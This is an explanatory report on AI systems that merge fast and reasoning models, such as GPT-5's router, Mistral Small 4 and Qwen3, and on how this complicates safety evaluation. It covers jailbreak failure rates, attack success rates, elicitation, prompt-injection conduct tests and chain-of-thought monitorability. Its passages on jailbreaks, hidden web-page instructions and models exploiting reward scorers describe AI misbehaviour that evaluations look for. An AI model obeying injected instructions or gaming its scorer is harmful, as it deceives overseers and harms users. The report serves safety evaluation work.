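# AI systems that merge reasoning and multimodal models, and how this changes safety evaluation

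## What is being merged, and what a safety evaluation measures

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Until 2025, the companies that build these models mostly sold two separate kinds. One was quick and general, and could often handle pictures and sound. The other was slower because it worked through a problem in writing before answering. The companies have since merged the two into single systems that select, for each request, which model answers or how long to reason. This complicates safety testing, because test results are harder to interpret for a system that can answer in several ways than for a model that always answers in the same way.

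A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The text it writes for itself on the way is its chain of thought. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published an unusually full recipe for making one. The Chinese company took an ordinary language model, gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and sampled 16 attempts at each. A fixed rule scored every attempt: did the final answer match the known one, or did the program pass its tests? Attempts that kept the reasoning between the right markers earned a second reward of equal weight. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem:

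$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$. Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely, within limits on how far any single update could change the model. The score depended only on the result of the reasoning, not its content, but the chains of thought still grew longer during training.

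A multimodal model takes in, and sometimes produces, more than text. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepts text, audio, images and video, and one neural network processes all of it. The average delay before it answers speech is 320 milliseconds, about the pace of human conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). (A system card is the document in which a developer reports the tests made on a model at release.)

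That delay is one reason to keep the two kinds apart. DeepSeek let its model write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, and later 65,536, and nobody in a spoken conversation will wait for that. Long reasoning also costs money. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) gives a price of $15 per million output tokens, including thinking, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning added 15 cents to a reply. When OpenAI (2024) launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it left out web browsing and file and image uploads, limited subscribers to 30 messages a week, and told them that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common cases. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) warned that o1-preview was not a simple step up from GPT-4o, because its better reasoning came with major trade-offs in cost and performance.

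The training differed too. DeepSeek trained its first model only on problems whose answers a rule could check, such as sums, which excluded tasks like essay writing. The model was weak at writing and open questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To fix this, the company added several more training stages, with non-reasoning examples and a learned scorer that predicts which answers people prefer. It used the scorer only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use might teach the model to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

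So customers had to choose a model for each question, and many chose badly or disliked choosing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the problem in a February 2025 post, writing, "We hate the model picker as much as you do" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said he wanted a system that would determine when to think for a long time and when not to. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the first hybrid reasoning model on the market, meaning one set of weights (the numbers that training fixes) that can answer with or without a chain of thought. Anthropic argued that a model should work like a person, who uses a single brain for both quick replies and deep reflection, though this is more an analogy than a reason. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the more practical reason that a single model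 is cheaper and simpler to run than two.

### Three ways of joining them

The least invasive method leaves the models unchanged and adds a router, a component that reads each request and selects which model or mode answers it. A mode is a way of answering, such as directly or after reasoning. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5, with a router that selects between a fast model and a reasoning model.

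The second design is the hybrid model with a switch that the user or developer sets. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), developers usually build the switch by adding a control token to the prompt and training the model on example answers with and without reasoning. Qwen3's direct answers include an empty block where the reasoning would go. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) defines hybrid thinking as an interface in which a token from the user selects between two response behaviours in one model. This definition fits because the model has learned to follow the token as a request, and the token does not disable its ability to reason.

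In the third design, the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes recent Claude models this way and calls the design adaptive thinking. The user can still set an effort level, which guides the amount of reasoning without fixing it.

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing methods of switching between thinking modes, defines a mode $m$ as a control parameter that sets how many tokens a model may use for its chain of thought $\tau$ before the answer $a$. The available modes can be two options (think or don't think), a set of levels (low, medium, high), or any number of tokens from zero up to a maximum. A full response to a query $q$ is the pair $r = (\tau, a)$. There are three strategies for choosing $m$.

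With the first strategy, switching by prompt, the model $\pi_\theta$ receives the query together with instructions $T$ on judging difficulty, and picks the mode implicitly while it writes:

$$r \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, T, m)$$

There is one pass and no separate moment of decision. An observer can only infer the choice afterwards, from how much reasoning appeared.

Switching by router splits the work. A router $\pi_\psi$ looks at the query and names a mode, and the model then answers in that mode:

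$$\hat m = \pi_\psi(q), \qquad r \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, \hat m)$$

The router makes its choice before the answer begins, so a tester with access can log it. In the simplest version that Ning and colleagues built, the model that answers also acts as the router. For routing, it runs with reasoning off or at low effort and a limit of 256 tokens, and it is told to classify the problem's difficulty and return a mode. Routers in commercial products may choose between different models as well as between modes of one model.

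The last strategy, which Ning and colleagues call speculative, changes mode part-way through. The model starts in mode $m_0$ while a trigger function $f$ watches the output. If $f$ fires at token $t^*$, the model carries on in another mode $m_t$, with what it has already written still in front of it:

$$r \sim \begin{cases} \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, m_0) & \text{if } f \text{ never fires} \\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, m_t, \tau_{1:t^*}) & \text{if } f \text{ fires at } t^* \end{cases}$$

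One version of the trigger uses a list of 55 words and phrases that suggest doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm". Another fires when entropy exceeds a set threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens.

All of these signals concern difficulty or uncertainty rather than harm, and a dangerous request can be very easy to answer. HRBench was not built to examine this. Its problems are single-turn questions in mathematics, science and code. Ning and colleagues note that they have not explored multi-step tool use, where a model's mode choices compound.

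### Mistral Small 4

Mistral Small 4, released by the French company Mistral on 16 March 2026, is a clear example of the second design (Mistral, 2026). It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the weights. It has 119 billion parameters (individual weights), divided among 128 "experts". Four experts handle each token, so only about 6 billion parameters are used at a time. Mistral presented it as its first model to unify Magistral (its reasoning model), Pixtral (its image model) and Devstral (its model for coding with tools). The same announcement later lists the merged models as Magistral, Devstral and Mistral Small (the ordinary chat model). Both lists seem fair, since vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide for people running the model on their own machines, describes a merger of the chat, reasoning and coding families in which images enter through a Pixtral-style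 encoder. The encoder processes images of up to 1,540 by 1,540 pixels in patches 14 pixels wide, and another component converts its output into a form that the language model can use alongside text.

A parameter called reasoning_effort controls the switch and has two settings, "none" and "high". Mistral's model card describes "none" as not using reasoning, but the company's developer documentation, *Reasoning*, says that the model thinks minimally and that the response omits the thinking text. A tester who receives an answer without thinking text therefore can't be sure that the model did no reasoning. The recommended temperature, which sets how much chance enters into the choice of each token, is 0.7 for "high" and anything from 0 to 0.7 for "none", depending on the task. A tester who follows this advice may therefore change the temperature along with the reasoning setting.

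In *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, Willison (2026) describes trying the model on release day through Mistral's own service, using a favourite informal test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. Willison could not find out how to set the reasoning effort, and the documentation turned up a week later. The model therefore drew its mangled bicycle at whatever the default effort was that day. A safety test run in the same week could also have lacked a record of the reasoning effort used.

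Mistral's *Models Overview* now lists versions of its older specialist models, Magistral, Pixtral and Devstral, as legacy models. The Decoder reported that a later merged model, Mistral Medium 3.5, replaced Magistral in the company's chat assistant and Devstral 2 in its coding tool. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) covered the October launch of Mistral Large 4, the company's largest model, which is multimodal and has a trillion parameters. Users can set its reasoning to low, medium or high effort but cannot switch it off. The full release dropped the preview's "none" level, so any test run on the preview at "none" describes a setting that customers of the full release cannot select.

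### What the tests measure

In this report, a configuration is the full specification of what is tested: model version, mode, effort level, input type, tools and safeguards. Safety evaluations measure four different things, which depend on the configuration in different ways.

The most familiar safety evaluation measures refusal. A tester sends the model harmful requests, some plain and some disguised to get past its safety training (a practice called jailbreaking), and counts the harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Testers usually send harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. They vary the disguise but keep the list of requests, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the mode and the grading rule fixed. With a reasoning model, testers must also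 decide whether the grading rule covers the chain of thought. A grader who reads only the final answer would pass a model that writes out a poison recipe in its reasoning and then declines the request. DeepSeek-AI faced the same choice in training, and judged helpfulness on the final answer alone but harmlessness on the reasoning and the answer together.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tries to find the most a model could do for someone determined to, for instance, build a weapon or break into a network. Bringing out the model's full ability is called elicitation. It normally means using the highest effort level, good tools, several attempts, and often a version of the model without its usual refusals, which would otherwise hide what it can do. Testers keep the tasks, the scoring and the budget of tokens and attempts fixed. The surrounding software also matters a good deal. Anthropic published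 two scores for the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet weights on a test of ordinary programming. In one set-up, the model worked through a single session with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. In the other, it made several attempts in parallel, software threw out those that broke existing tests, and a scoring model picked the best of the rest.

A model with tools can also do harm that nobody asked for, for example by deleting files or obeying an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page (a prompt injection). To test conduct, testers put the model in a staged environment and observe what it does. They fix the scenario, tools, permissions, instructions and definition of a violation, but let the model choose its steps. Differences in effort level can make these tests misleading. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the setting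 governs how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it checks, and how far it proceeds before consulting the user. Two runs at different effort levels therefore differ in how much the model does, and so in how many chances it has to do something wrong.

The fourth property is monitorability, which is how well an observer can infer what a model did, and why, from its chain of thought, its actions or both. The tester uses cases where the truth is already known, for example because the model received a planted hint, and checks whether a monitor (a person or another model) can recover it. The tester keeps the monitor and the material it may read fixed. This test depends on the mode more directly than any other, because a monitor has only the answer and the actions when the model answers without a chain of thought.

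For a system that moves between configurations, the arithmetic of the refusal test looks like this. Let $p(q)$ be the share of harmful requests that take the form $q$, let $w(c \mid q)$ be the chance that the system answers $q$ in configuration $c$, and let $s(q, c)$ be the chance that the answer is then harmful. The attack success rate in use is

$$R = \sum_q p(q) \sum_c w(c \mid q)\, s(q, c)$$

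A test in one configuration estimates $s$ for that configuration but doesn't estimate $w$. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks succeed 2% of the time when the model reasons and 10% when it doesn't, and that the system responds to 80% of harmful requests without reasoning. The success rate in use is then 8.4%, but a developer who tested only with reasoning on would have reported 2%. Even 8.4% may understate the risk, because an attacker who learns which phrasings get a response without reasoning could use only those and raise the rate to 10%.

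The other three kinds of test don't average in this way. A capability ceiling should hold for the whole system if the tester found the strongest configuration. That makes it the most robust of the four under merging, although the condition is a large assumption. Conduct is harder to test because the mode can change at every step. A run of 20 steps with two modes has about a million possible sequences, and no one will test them all. A monitor has the least to read on requests that the system classified as easy. Each test result applies to a particular configuration, so it is unclear what it shows about a system that changes configuration by itself.

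## GPT-5 and the router that chooses between two models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to replace the long list of models that ChatGPT users had been choosing from. GPT-5 is itself several models. According to OpenAI's summary of the system card, the fast one, gpt-5-main, succeeds GPT-4o and answers most questions. A slower one, gpt-5-thinking, reasons before it answers and succeeds o3, the company's previous reasoning model. A router picks between them for each request. When a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions called gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini take over, so any of four models could answer an ordinary ChatGPT request.

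The router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer will need tools, and any explicit sign of what the user wants, such as the phrase "think hard about this". The wording of a request can therefore affect which model answers it. OpenAI also keeps retraining the router on data from live use, including when users switch models by hand, which responses they prefer, and how often the answers are correct. These signals all measure usefulness rather than harm, so retraining could move harmful requests from one model to the other without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

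Developers who used OpenAI's API had direct access to gpt-5-thinking and two smaller versions of it. Outside researchers who tested GPT-5 through the API bypassed the router, so their results covered only part of the system that ChatGPT users had. OpenAI presented the two-model arrangement as temporary and planned to put both models' abilities into a single model "in the near future", which took a year.

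### The same tests on both models

The GPT-5 system card focuses on gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking as separate models, with results for the others in an appendix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) directly compares both GPT-5 models and their successors on the same tests. By then, OpenAI called the fast model GPT-5 Instant. The earlier of the two Instant versions in the comparison dates from 15 August, eight days after launch. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer that day without increasing flattery on its internal tests.

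OpenAI scores each model by the share of its responses that do not break the relevant content policy. The table below shows some of these scores converted to failure rates, in per cent, so lower is better.

| Test | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant (15 Aug) | GPT-5 Instant (3 Oct) | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 13.5 | 30.0 | 19.3 | 14.0 | 14.7 |
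| Violent crime | 4.6 | 21.7 | 13.8 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Harassment | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Hate | 11.7 | 26.0 | 19.4 | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Sexual content | 9.4 | 21.8 | 4.9 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| Self-harm instructions | 2.1 | 14.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental health | 53.4 | 74.9 | 5.6 | 31.6 | 11.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1.4 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Jailbreaks | 2.6 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
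| Self-harm, with an image | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

In August 2025, the choice of model had a large effect on safety test results. GPT-5 Thinking failed less often than the August version of Instant in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content, and the two tied at 3.4% on personal data. The widest gap in percentage points was on jailbreaks, where Instant failed on 31.7% of requests and Thinking on 2.6%. For that test, OpenAI adapted an academic benchmark called StrongReject by inserting known jailbreaks into requests from its disallowed-content tests and grading the answers by the same policies.

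The difference almost disappeared with images. OpenAI tested combinations of text and pictures in six categories, and the two models were never more than 0.8 percentage points apart. Instant did slightly better on self-harm and erotic content. The jailbreak results would not have predicted this, but both models scored close to perfect on the image tests, so those tests could not have revealed much of a gap.

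These failure rates are much higher than a typical user would encounter. OpenAI warns that they do not represent average traffic, because it built the disallowed-content tests from difficult conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It does not name those models. If many of the conversations came from earlier fast models, the comparison would be biased against Instant.

The comparison also can't show how much of the gap comes from reasoning. Both models had the same general kind of safety training, which OpenAI calls safe-completions, but they have separate weights and could differ in many other ways.

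OpenAI compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The share of correct answers fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate (wrong answers given as if they were true) rose from 49% to 52%. The October update was meant to improve responses to people in distress, and it did so well enough that OpenAI began sending such conversations to Instant instead of its reasoning models.

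All five columns of results in the November addendum give failure rates for individual models. OpenAI mentions GPT-5.1 Auto, the routed option that was supposed to choose a model for most users, but reports no scores from tests run through the router. The addendum therefore gives no failure rate for the system as a whole.

### The failure rate of a routed system

The overall rate follows from the individual ones, provided that the tester also knows how the router behaves. The sum from the previous section carries over, with models in place of configurations: $p(q)$ is still the share of harmful requests that take the form $q$, $w(m \mid q)$ is now the probability that the router sends $q$ to model $m$, and $f(q, m)$ is the probability that model $m$ then gives a harmful answer. The probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has the form $q$, goes to $m$ and gets a harmful answer is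 the product of the three. Each request has one form and goes to one model, so these cases never overlap, and their probabilities add up to the failure rate of the whole system:

$$F = \sum_q \sum_m p(q)\, w(m \mid q)\, f(q, m)$$

The sum becomes simpler if the router sends the same share $w$ of every kind of harmful request to the thinking model:

$$F = w\, f_{\text{think}} + (1 - w)\, f_{\text{fast}}$$

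Here $f_{\text{think}}$ and $f_{\text{fast}}$ are the two models' average failure rates.

In an invented example, the fast model fails on 8% of harmful requests and the thinking model on 1%. If the router sends 70% of them to the fast model and 30% to the thinking model, the system fails on $0.7 \times 8\% + 0.3 \times 1\% = 5.9\%$. With a 95/5 split, it fails on 7.65%. If the developer then retrains the router, perhaps because users preferred the longer answers, and the split becomes 50/50, the failure rate drops to 4.5%. Neither model's weights have changed, so the numbers in a system card that reports the models separately would stay the same.

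Even the correct split isn't always enough, because the router may treat some harmful requests differently from others. Write $w(q)$ for the probability that $q$ goes to the thinking model, and $d(q)$ for the amount by which the fast model's failure rate on $q$ exceeds the thinking model's. With bars for averages over all harmful requests, the general formula for two models becomes

$$F = \bar f_{\text{fast}} - \bar w\, \bar d - \text{Cov}(w, d)$$

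The covariance in the last term is positive when the router tends to send requests to the thinking model where doing so helps most, and negative when it tends to send those where it helps less. In the invented example, suppose half of the harmful requests look complicated and half look simple. The fast model fails on 4% of the complicated ones and 12% of the simple ones, which still averages 8%, and the thinking model fails on 1% of both. A router that judges by complexity might send 60% of the complicated requests to the thinking model and none of the simple ones. The overall split is still 70/30, but the failure rate is 7.1% instead of 5.9%. A router that did the reverse would lower it to 4.7%. A tester who knew only the two models' average failure rates and the overall split could not tell these routers apart.

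The mini models add two more terms to the sum. They may well handle a larger share of harmful requests than of ordinary ones, because someone who tries hundreds of jailbreaks in an afternoon is more likely than most people to reach a usage limit.

Shortly after the launch, Altman said that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These figures cover use in general, and harmful requests may split quite differently, but they allow a rough estimate. If 7% of jailbreak attempts had gone to GPT-5 Thinking and the rest to the August version of Instant, the combined failure rate on OpenAI's jailbreak test would have been 29.7%. At 24%, it would have been 24.7%. Both rates are far closer to Instant's 31.7%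 than to Thinking's 2.6%, so the Thinking score alone would have greatly overstated GPT-5's resistance to jailbreaks for most users.

### Two models that change separately

The router is only one source of change, because OpenAI also updates the models on different schedules. The 3 October update to Instant cut its jailbreak failure rate by more than half, to 15.0%. With 7% of requests going to the thinking model, that update would have lowered the combined rate from 29.7% to 14.1%. Sending 24% of requests to the thinking model, the share for Plus subscribers, could not have lowered it nearly as much.

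OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, and its two models moved in opposite directions on several tests. Instant did better than its October version on harassment and hate, and its jailbreak failures fell to 2.4%. Thinking got worse on harassment (from 18.5% to 25.3%), hate and sexual content. OpenAI called these light regressions and said it was working on them. It also reported that Thinking's failures on self-harm requests with images rose from 2.4% to 6.4%. Instant also got worse on some tests, notably mental health and emotional reliance, but it still did much better than Thinking on both.

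This reverses some of the August advice for testers. With GPT-5.1, the reasoning model became the riskier choice for harassing requests, where it had previously been the safer one. On jailbreaks, the two models were now so close (2.4% and 3.3%) that the router could hardly affect the result. Making both models do equally well on every kind of request is probably the most reliable way to make a routed system testable, because it then doesn't matter which one answers.

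GPT-5.1 Instant brought a complication of its own. It could decide to reason before responding, which OpenAI called adaptive reasoning, while GPT-5.1 Auto continued to choose between Instant and Thinking. A request could therefore pass through two decisions, the router's choice of a model and then Instant's choice of whether to think. If Instant reasons on $q$ with probability $a(q)$, its failure rate is itself a mixture:

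$$f(q, \text{Instant}) = a(q)\, f_{\text{reasoned}}(q) + \bigl(1 - a(q)\bigr)\, f_{\text{direct}}(q)$$

OpenAI's single figure of 2.4% depends on how often Instant reasoned during the jailbreak test, and the addendum does not report how often it did. A long, contrived jailbreak might prompt more reasoning than a short, plain request for the same information. If so, we could infer little from the test about how Instant handles the plain request.

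OpenAI also published early measurements from live use, in which it gave different models to different groups of users and compared how often undesired responses occurred. The results did not always agree with the prepared tests. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the prepared test but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. The two may differ because the prepared test uses very long conversations seeded with bad replies from earlier models, and such conversations are rare in practice. Live measurements reflect the natural mix of requests that each model receives, but they are imprecise because undesired responses are so rare that a small trial catches few of them. OpenAI reported low confidence in most of the other live results.

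OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) still covered both GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI then released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later, each with its own system card. After that, ChatGPT subscribers with automatic switching turned on moved between models with different version numbers and safety documents.

The GPT-5.3 Instant card reports both improvements and regressions from GPT-5.2 Instant. Failures on non-violent crime fell from 16.8% to 7.9%, while failures rose from 7.4% to 13.4% on sexual content and from 14.8% to 21.9% on graphic violence. OpenAI says the new model scores above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant on average. An unweighted average of the eight categories puts it slightly below both, so the company presumably gave some categories more weight.

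OpenAI also estimated what share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would break each policy in ordinary use, based on the mix of conversations people had been having with GPT-5.2 Thinking. For harassment, it expected 99.9534% of outputs to be acceptable, or roughly one violation in 2,100. This estimate is closer than the hard-case results to what the routed formula requires, because it weights conversations by how often they occur. But the weights come from conversations that reached GPT-5.2 Thinking, whether through the router or because a user had selected it. If the router starts sending a different mix of conversations, the estimate becomes out of date even if the model stays the same.

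The clearest evidence that the two lines moved in different directions comes from the GPT-5.1 addendum, which reports results for both on the same tests. Comparing them across separate cards is harder, and scores from different dates can't safely be combined. GPT-5.1 Instant failed on 14.7% of the non-violent crime cases in the November addendum and 34.4% of those in the GPT-5.3 card. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, published in May 2026, OpenAI explains that scores for older models come from their latest versions and vary somewhat between runs. A 20-point gap seems too large for those differences to explain, and a change in the test cases is more likely. OpenAI also ran the GPT-5.5 tests on the base model without ChatGPT's safeguards, so the results leave out another part of the system that people use.

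### From a router to a slider

OpenAI began to give users more control over the router within a week of the launch. The Decoder reported that some users had found it opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected its real purpose was to send expensive requests to cheaper models. On 12 August 2025, OpenAI added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". It also allowed Plus subscribers 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking, after which the mini version took over. In September it let paying users set how long the thinking model reasons. The new default for Plus, "Standard", was shorter than the old one, so the typical amount of reasoning changed under the same model name.

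On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, so they got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it wanted to maximise choice and, according to The Decoder, that these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. An unnamed source blamed the waiting time: reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. Cost probably played a part too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argued that OpenAI was counting on many free users not to notice which model they had.

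There is still a good case for the router. Most people don't know that ChatGPT contains models with different abilities, and many who do can't tell which one suits their question. By Altman's figures, less than 1% of free users' activity involved reasoning when they chose the model themselves, and the router raised that to 7%. Many of the additional reasoning answers must have gone to people who would never have looked for a better model. Someone with a complicated question about a contract or a medicine could get a more careful answer without knowing that one was available.

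The same feature makes testing hard, because testers need to know how often each model answers each kind of request, and OpenAI can change that at any time by retraining the router. Removing the router makes the free version of ChatGPT easier to test, since nearly everyone gets Instant. The formula still includes $w$, but users now set it by choosing when to use reasoning, and they are unlikely to do so in the same proportions for every kind of request.

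It could be hard to tell which model had answered. While GPT-5.5 was current, ChatGPT displayed a record of the thinking whenever a user had selected Thinking manually. OpenAI noted that the record might not appear if Instant passed a request to Thinking automatically and the reasoning was brief. A tester using the ordinary app could then credit Instant with an answer that Thinking had written. The mini models raise a similar problem. OpenAI replaced the one behind Instant in April 2026 and again in July, but neither replacement appeared in the menu because these models serve only as fallbacks. A tester would have had to use up the allowance to reach one.

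The amount of reasoning behind a named setting can also change. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the "Standard" and "Light" thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses. It accidentally shortened "Extended" too, and restored it only on 4 February. For those 25 days, anyone who tested the model on "Extended" was testing it with less reasoning than before. OpenAI disclosed this in its release notes, which also said that it adjusts default thinking times periodically and that they are not comparable between models. Users could also press an "Answer now" button to cut the reasoning short and get an immediate answer, which is a different condition from answering with no reasoning or after completing it.

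OpenAI reduced the router's role for paying users in stages. In March 2026, it made automatic switching an option in a configuration menu. In June, it replaced the old thinking times with levels called Medium, High and Extra High, and let users choose whether Instant would switch to Medium when a question seemed to need it. On 6 August, the company carried out its original plan. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave Plus and Pro subscribers both instant and reasoned answers, with a slider to set the amount of thinking. OpenAI wanted a move to higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" button.

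A single model removes one of the testers' problems, since OpenAI can no longer update the two ends of the slider separately. But the name GPT-5.6 Sol still referred to two versions. OpenAI had tuned the newer one for everyday conversation and offered it only in ChatGPT's chat window, while its tools for longer tasks and for programming kept the earlier one.

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers. GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT on 7 October with the thinking-level slider in place. GPT-6 Sol handles every level from Instant to Extra High, and a separate Pro option uses the larger GPT-6 Astra. The October edition of OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told Plus and Pro users that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would no longer change the thinking level. Such phrases were among the signals the router used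 when GPT-5 launched.

Some automatic routing remains. The October help page says that ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. On the $200 Pro plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 at Medium. In December, ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's plan for companies, still had a setting that controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking by itself while Instant is selected. Two people who choose Instant, one on a Business account and one on a personal Plus account, may therefore get different amounts of reasoning for the same question.

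GPT-6 can also begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add to it later. Search Engine Journal, citing OpenAI's figures, reported that GPT-6 Instant starts answering questions that need a web search 44% sooner on average than GPT-5.6 Instant. Answering early makes it harder to separate direct answers from answers given after reasoning, because a user may read the start of a reply before the model finishes reasoning that might have changed it. A tester who grades only the finished reply could miss a harmful passage that the user had already seen.

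It is sometimes unclear which model users receive. According to OpenAI's release notes for 7 October, free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, and Search Engine Journal reported the same. The December edition of OpenAI's help page still lists their model as GPT-5.6 Luna. The Decoder reported that the December 2025 change to the free version affected hundreds of millions of people. A tester trying to reproduce what these users now receive would find two different models listed in OpenAI's documentation.

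## Qwen3 and the effect of switching reasoning on and off

GPT-5's two models had separate weights, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gap between their safety scores came from reasoning. The effect of reasoning is easier to study in Qwen3, a family of eight open-weight models that Alibaba released in April 2025. Its models are hybrids, so a tester can send the same request to the same weights with reasoning on and then off, and attribute any consistent difference to the mode.

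### How Qwen3 learned two modes

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of training after the usual training on large amounts of text. Alibaba first had the models imitate long chains of thought from an older reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on problems that an ordinary model could not solve without reasoning. In the second stage, the models learned by trial and error on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, much as DeepSeek's R1 had. During 170 steps of this training, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

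In the third stage, which Alibaba calls thinking mode fusion, the company added direct answers by training the models on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. It generated the examples with reasoning using the second-stage model, so that the new training would not erode what the model had learned. The examples without reasoning covered tasks such as coding, translation and role-play. In the last stage, Alibaba rewarded the models on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions to switch modes.

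Only the largest models went through this four-stage process. The six smaller ones were trained by distillation, first on a larger model's answers in both modes, and then on their own answers, with their token probabilities adjusted towards the larger model's. Distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process. Small and large Qwen3 models therefore differ in training as well as size, which complicates comparisons between them.

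A user can turn reasoning on or off by typing a short flag in a message, and the model follows the most recent flag in the conversation. A developer can instead set a parameter that inserts an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to its answer. The software can also cap the chain of thought by cutting it off at a set length and adding an instruction to answer now because time is limited. Alibaba never trained the models on unfinished reasoning, but they could answer from it once they had learned both modes.

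Comparing the two modes doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because Alibaba uses different sampling settings for each. In its tests, the temperature was 0.6 with reasoning on and 0.7 with it off. The direct mode also chose from a narrower range of likely tokens and had a repetition penalty, which the reasoning mode had only on two writing tests. As with Mistral Small 4, a tester who follows these settings changes more than the mode, but one who uses the same settings for both has to run at least one mode differently from how Alibaba does.

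### Separate models, then one model again

Alibaba gave up the hybrid design after three months. ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* dates the announcement to 21 July 2025. Nebius (2025), a cloud company, quotes the Qwen team as writing that it had "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" after talking with its users. The team would train "Instruct" models (which answer directly) and "Thinking" models separately to get the best quality from each. Alibaba soon split a smaller model in the same way, and Willison's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507* (2025) called the new policy a reversal of April's.

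Junyang Lin, who used to lead the Qwen team, explains in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the main difficulty in combining the two modes was the training data. A good direct model is brief, follows formats exactly and handles large volumes of repetitive work cheaply, while a good reasoning model spends many tokens on hard problems and explores alternatives. Unless developers mix the two kinds of data carefully, the reasoning becomes bloated and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. Lin concedes that the team did not get everything right, and says many business customers wanted only the cheap, direct behaviour.

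Alibaba's 2026 models mostly returned to a single set of weights for both modes. Qwen3.5 has both and reasons by default, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5*. So does Qwen3.8-27B, and Qwen's model card says users can turn reasoning off for each request. A copy of the card in Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 27B* lists three effort levels: low, medium and "xhigh", the default. The largest open-weight Qwen3.8 is an exception. Its card, reproduced in Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, lists direct answers without reasoning as an extra feature of Qwen3.8-Max, the version Alibaba hosts. Researchers who download the weights may therefore be unable to test a mode that Alibaba's paying customers use.

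Turning reasoning off can also differ from leaving the reasoning block empty. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of how well models decide without reasoning, reports that the two methods produce the same prompt for Qwen3.5, but that for Qwen3.8-27B the prompts differ by a line that sets the effort level. Qwen3.8-27B and several Google models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video with an empty block than with reasoning turned off.

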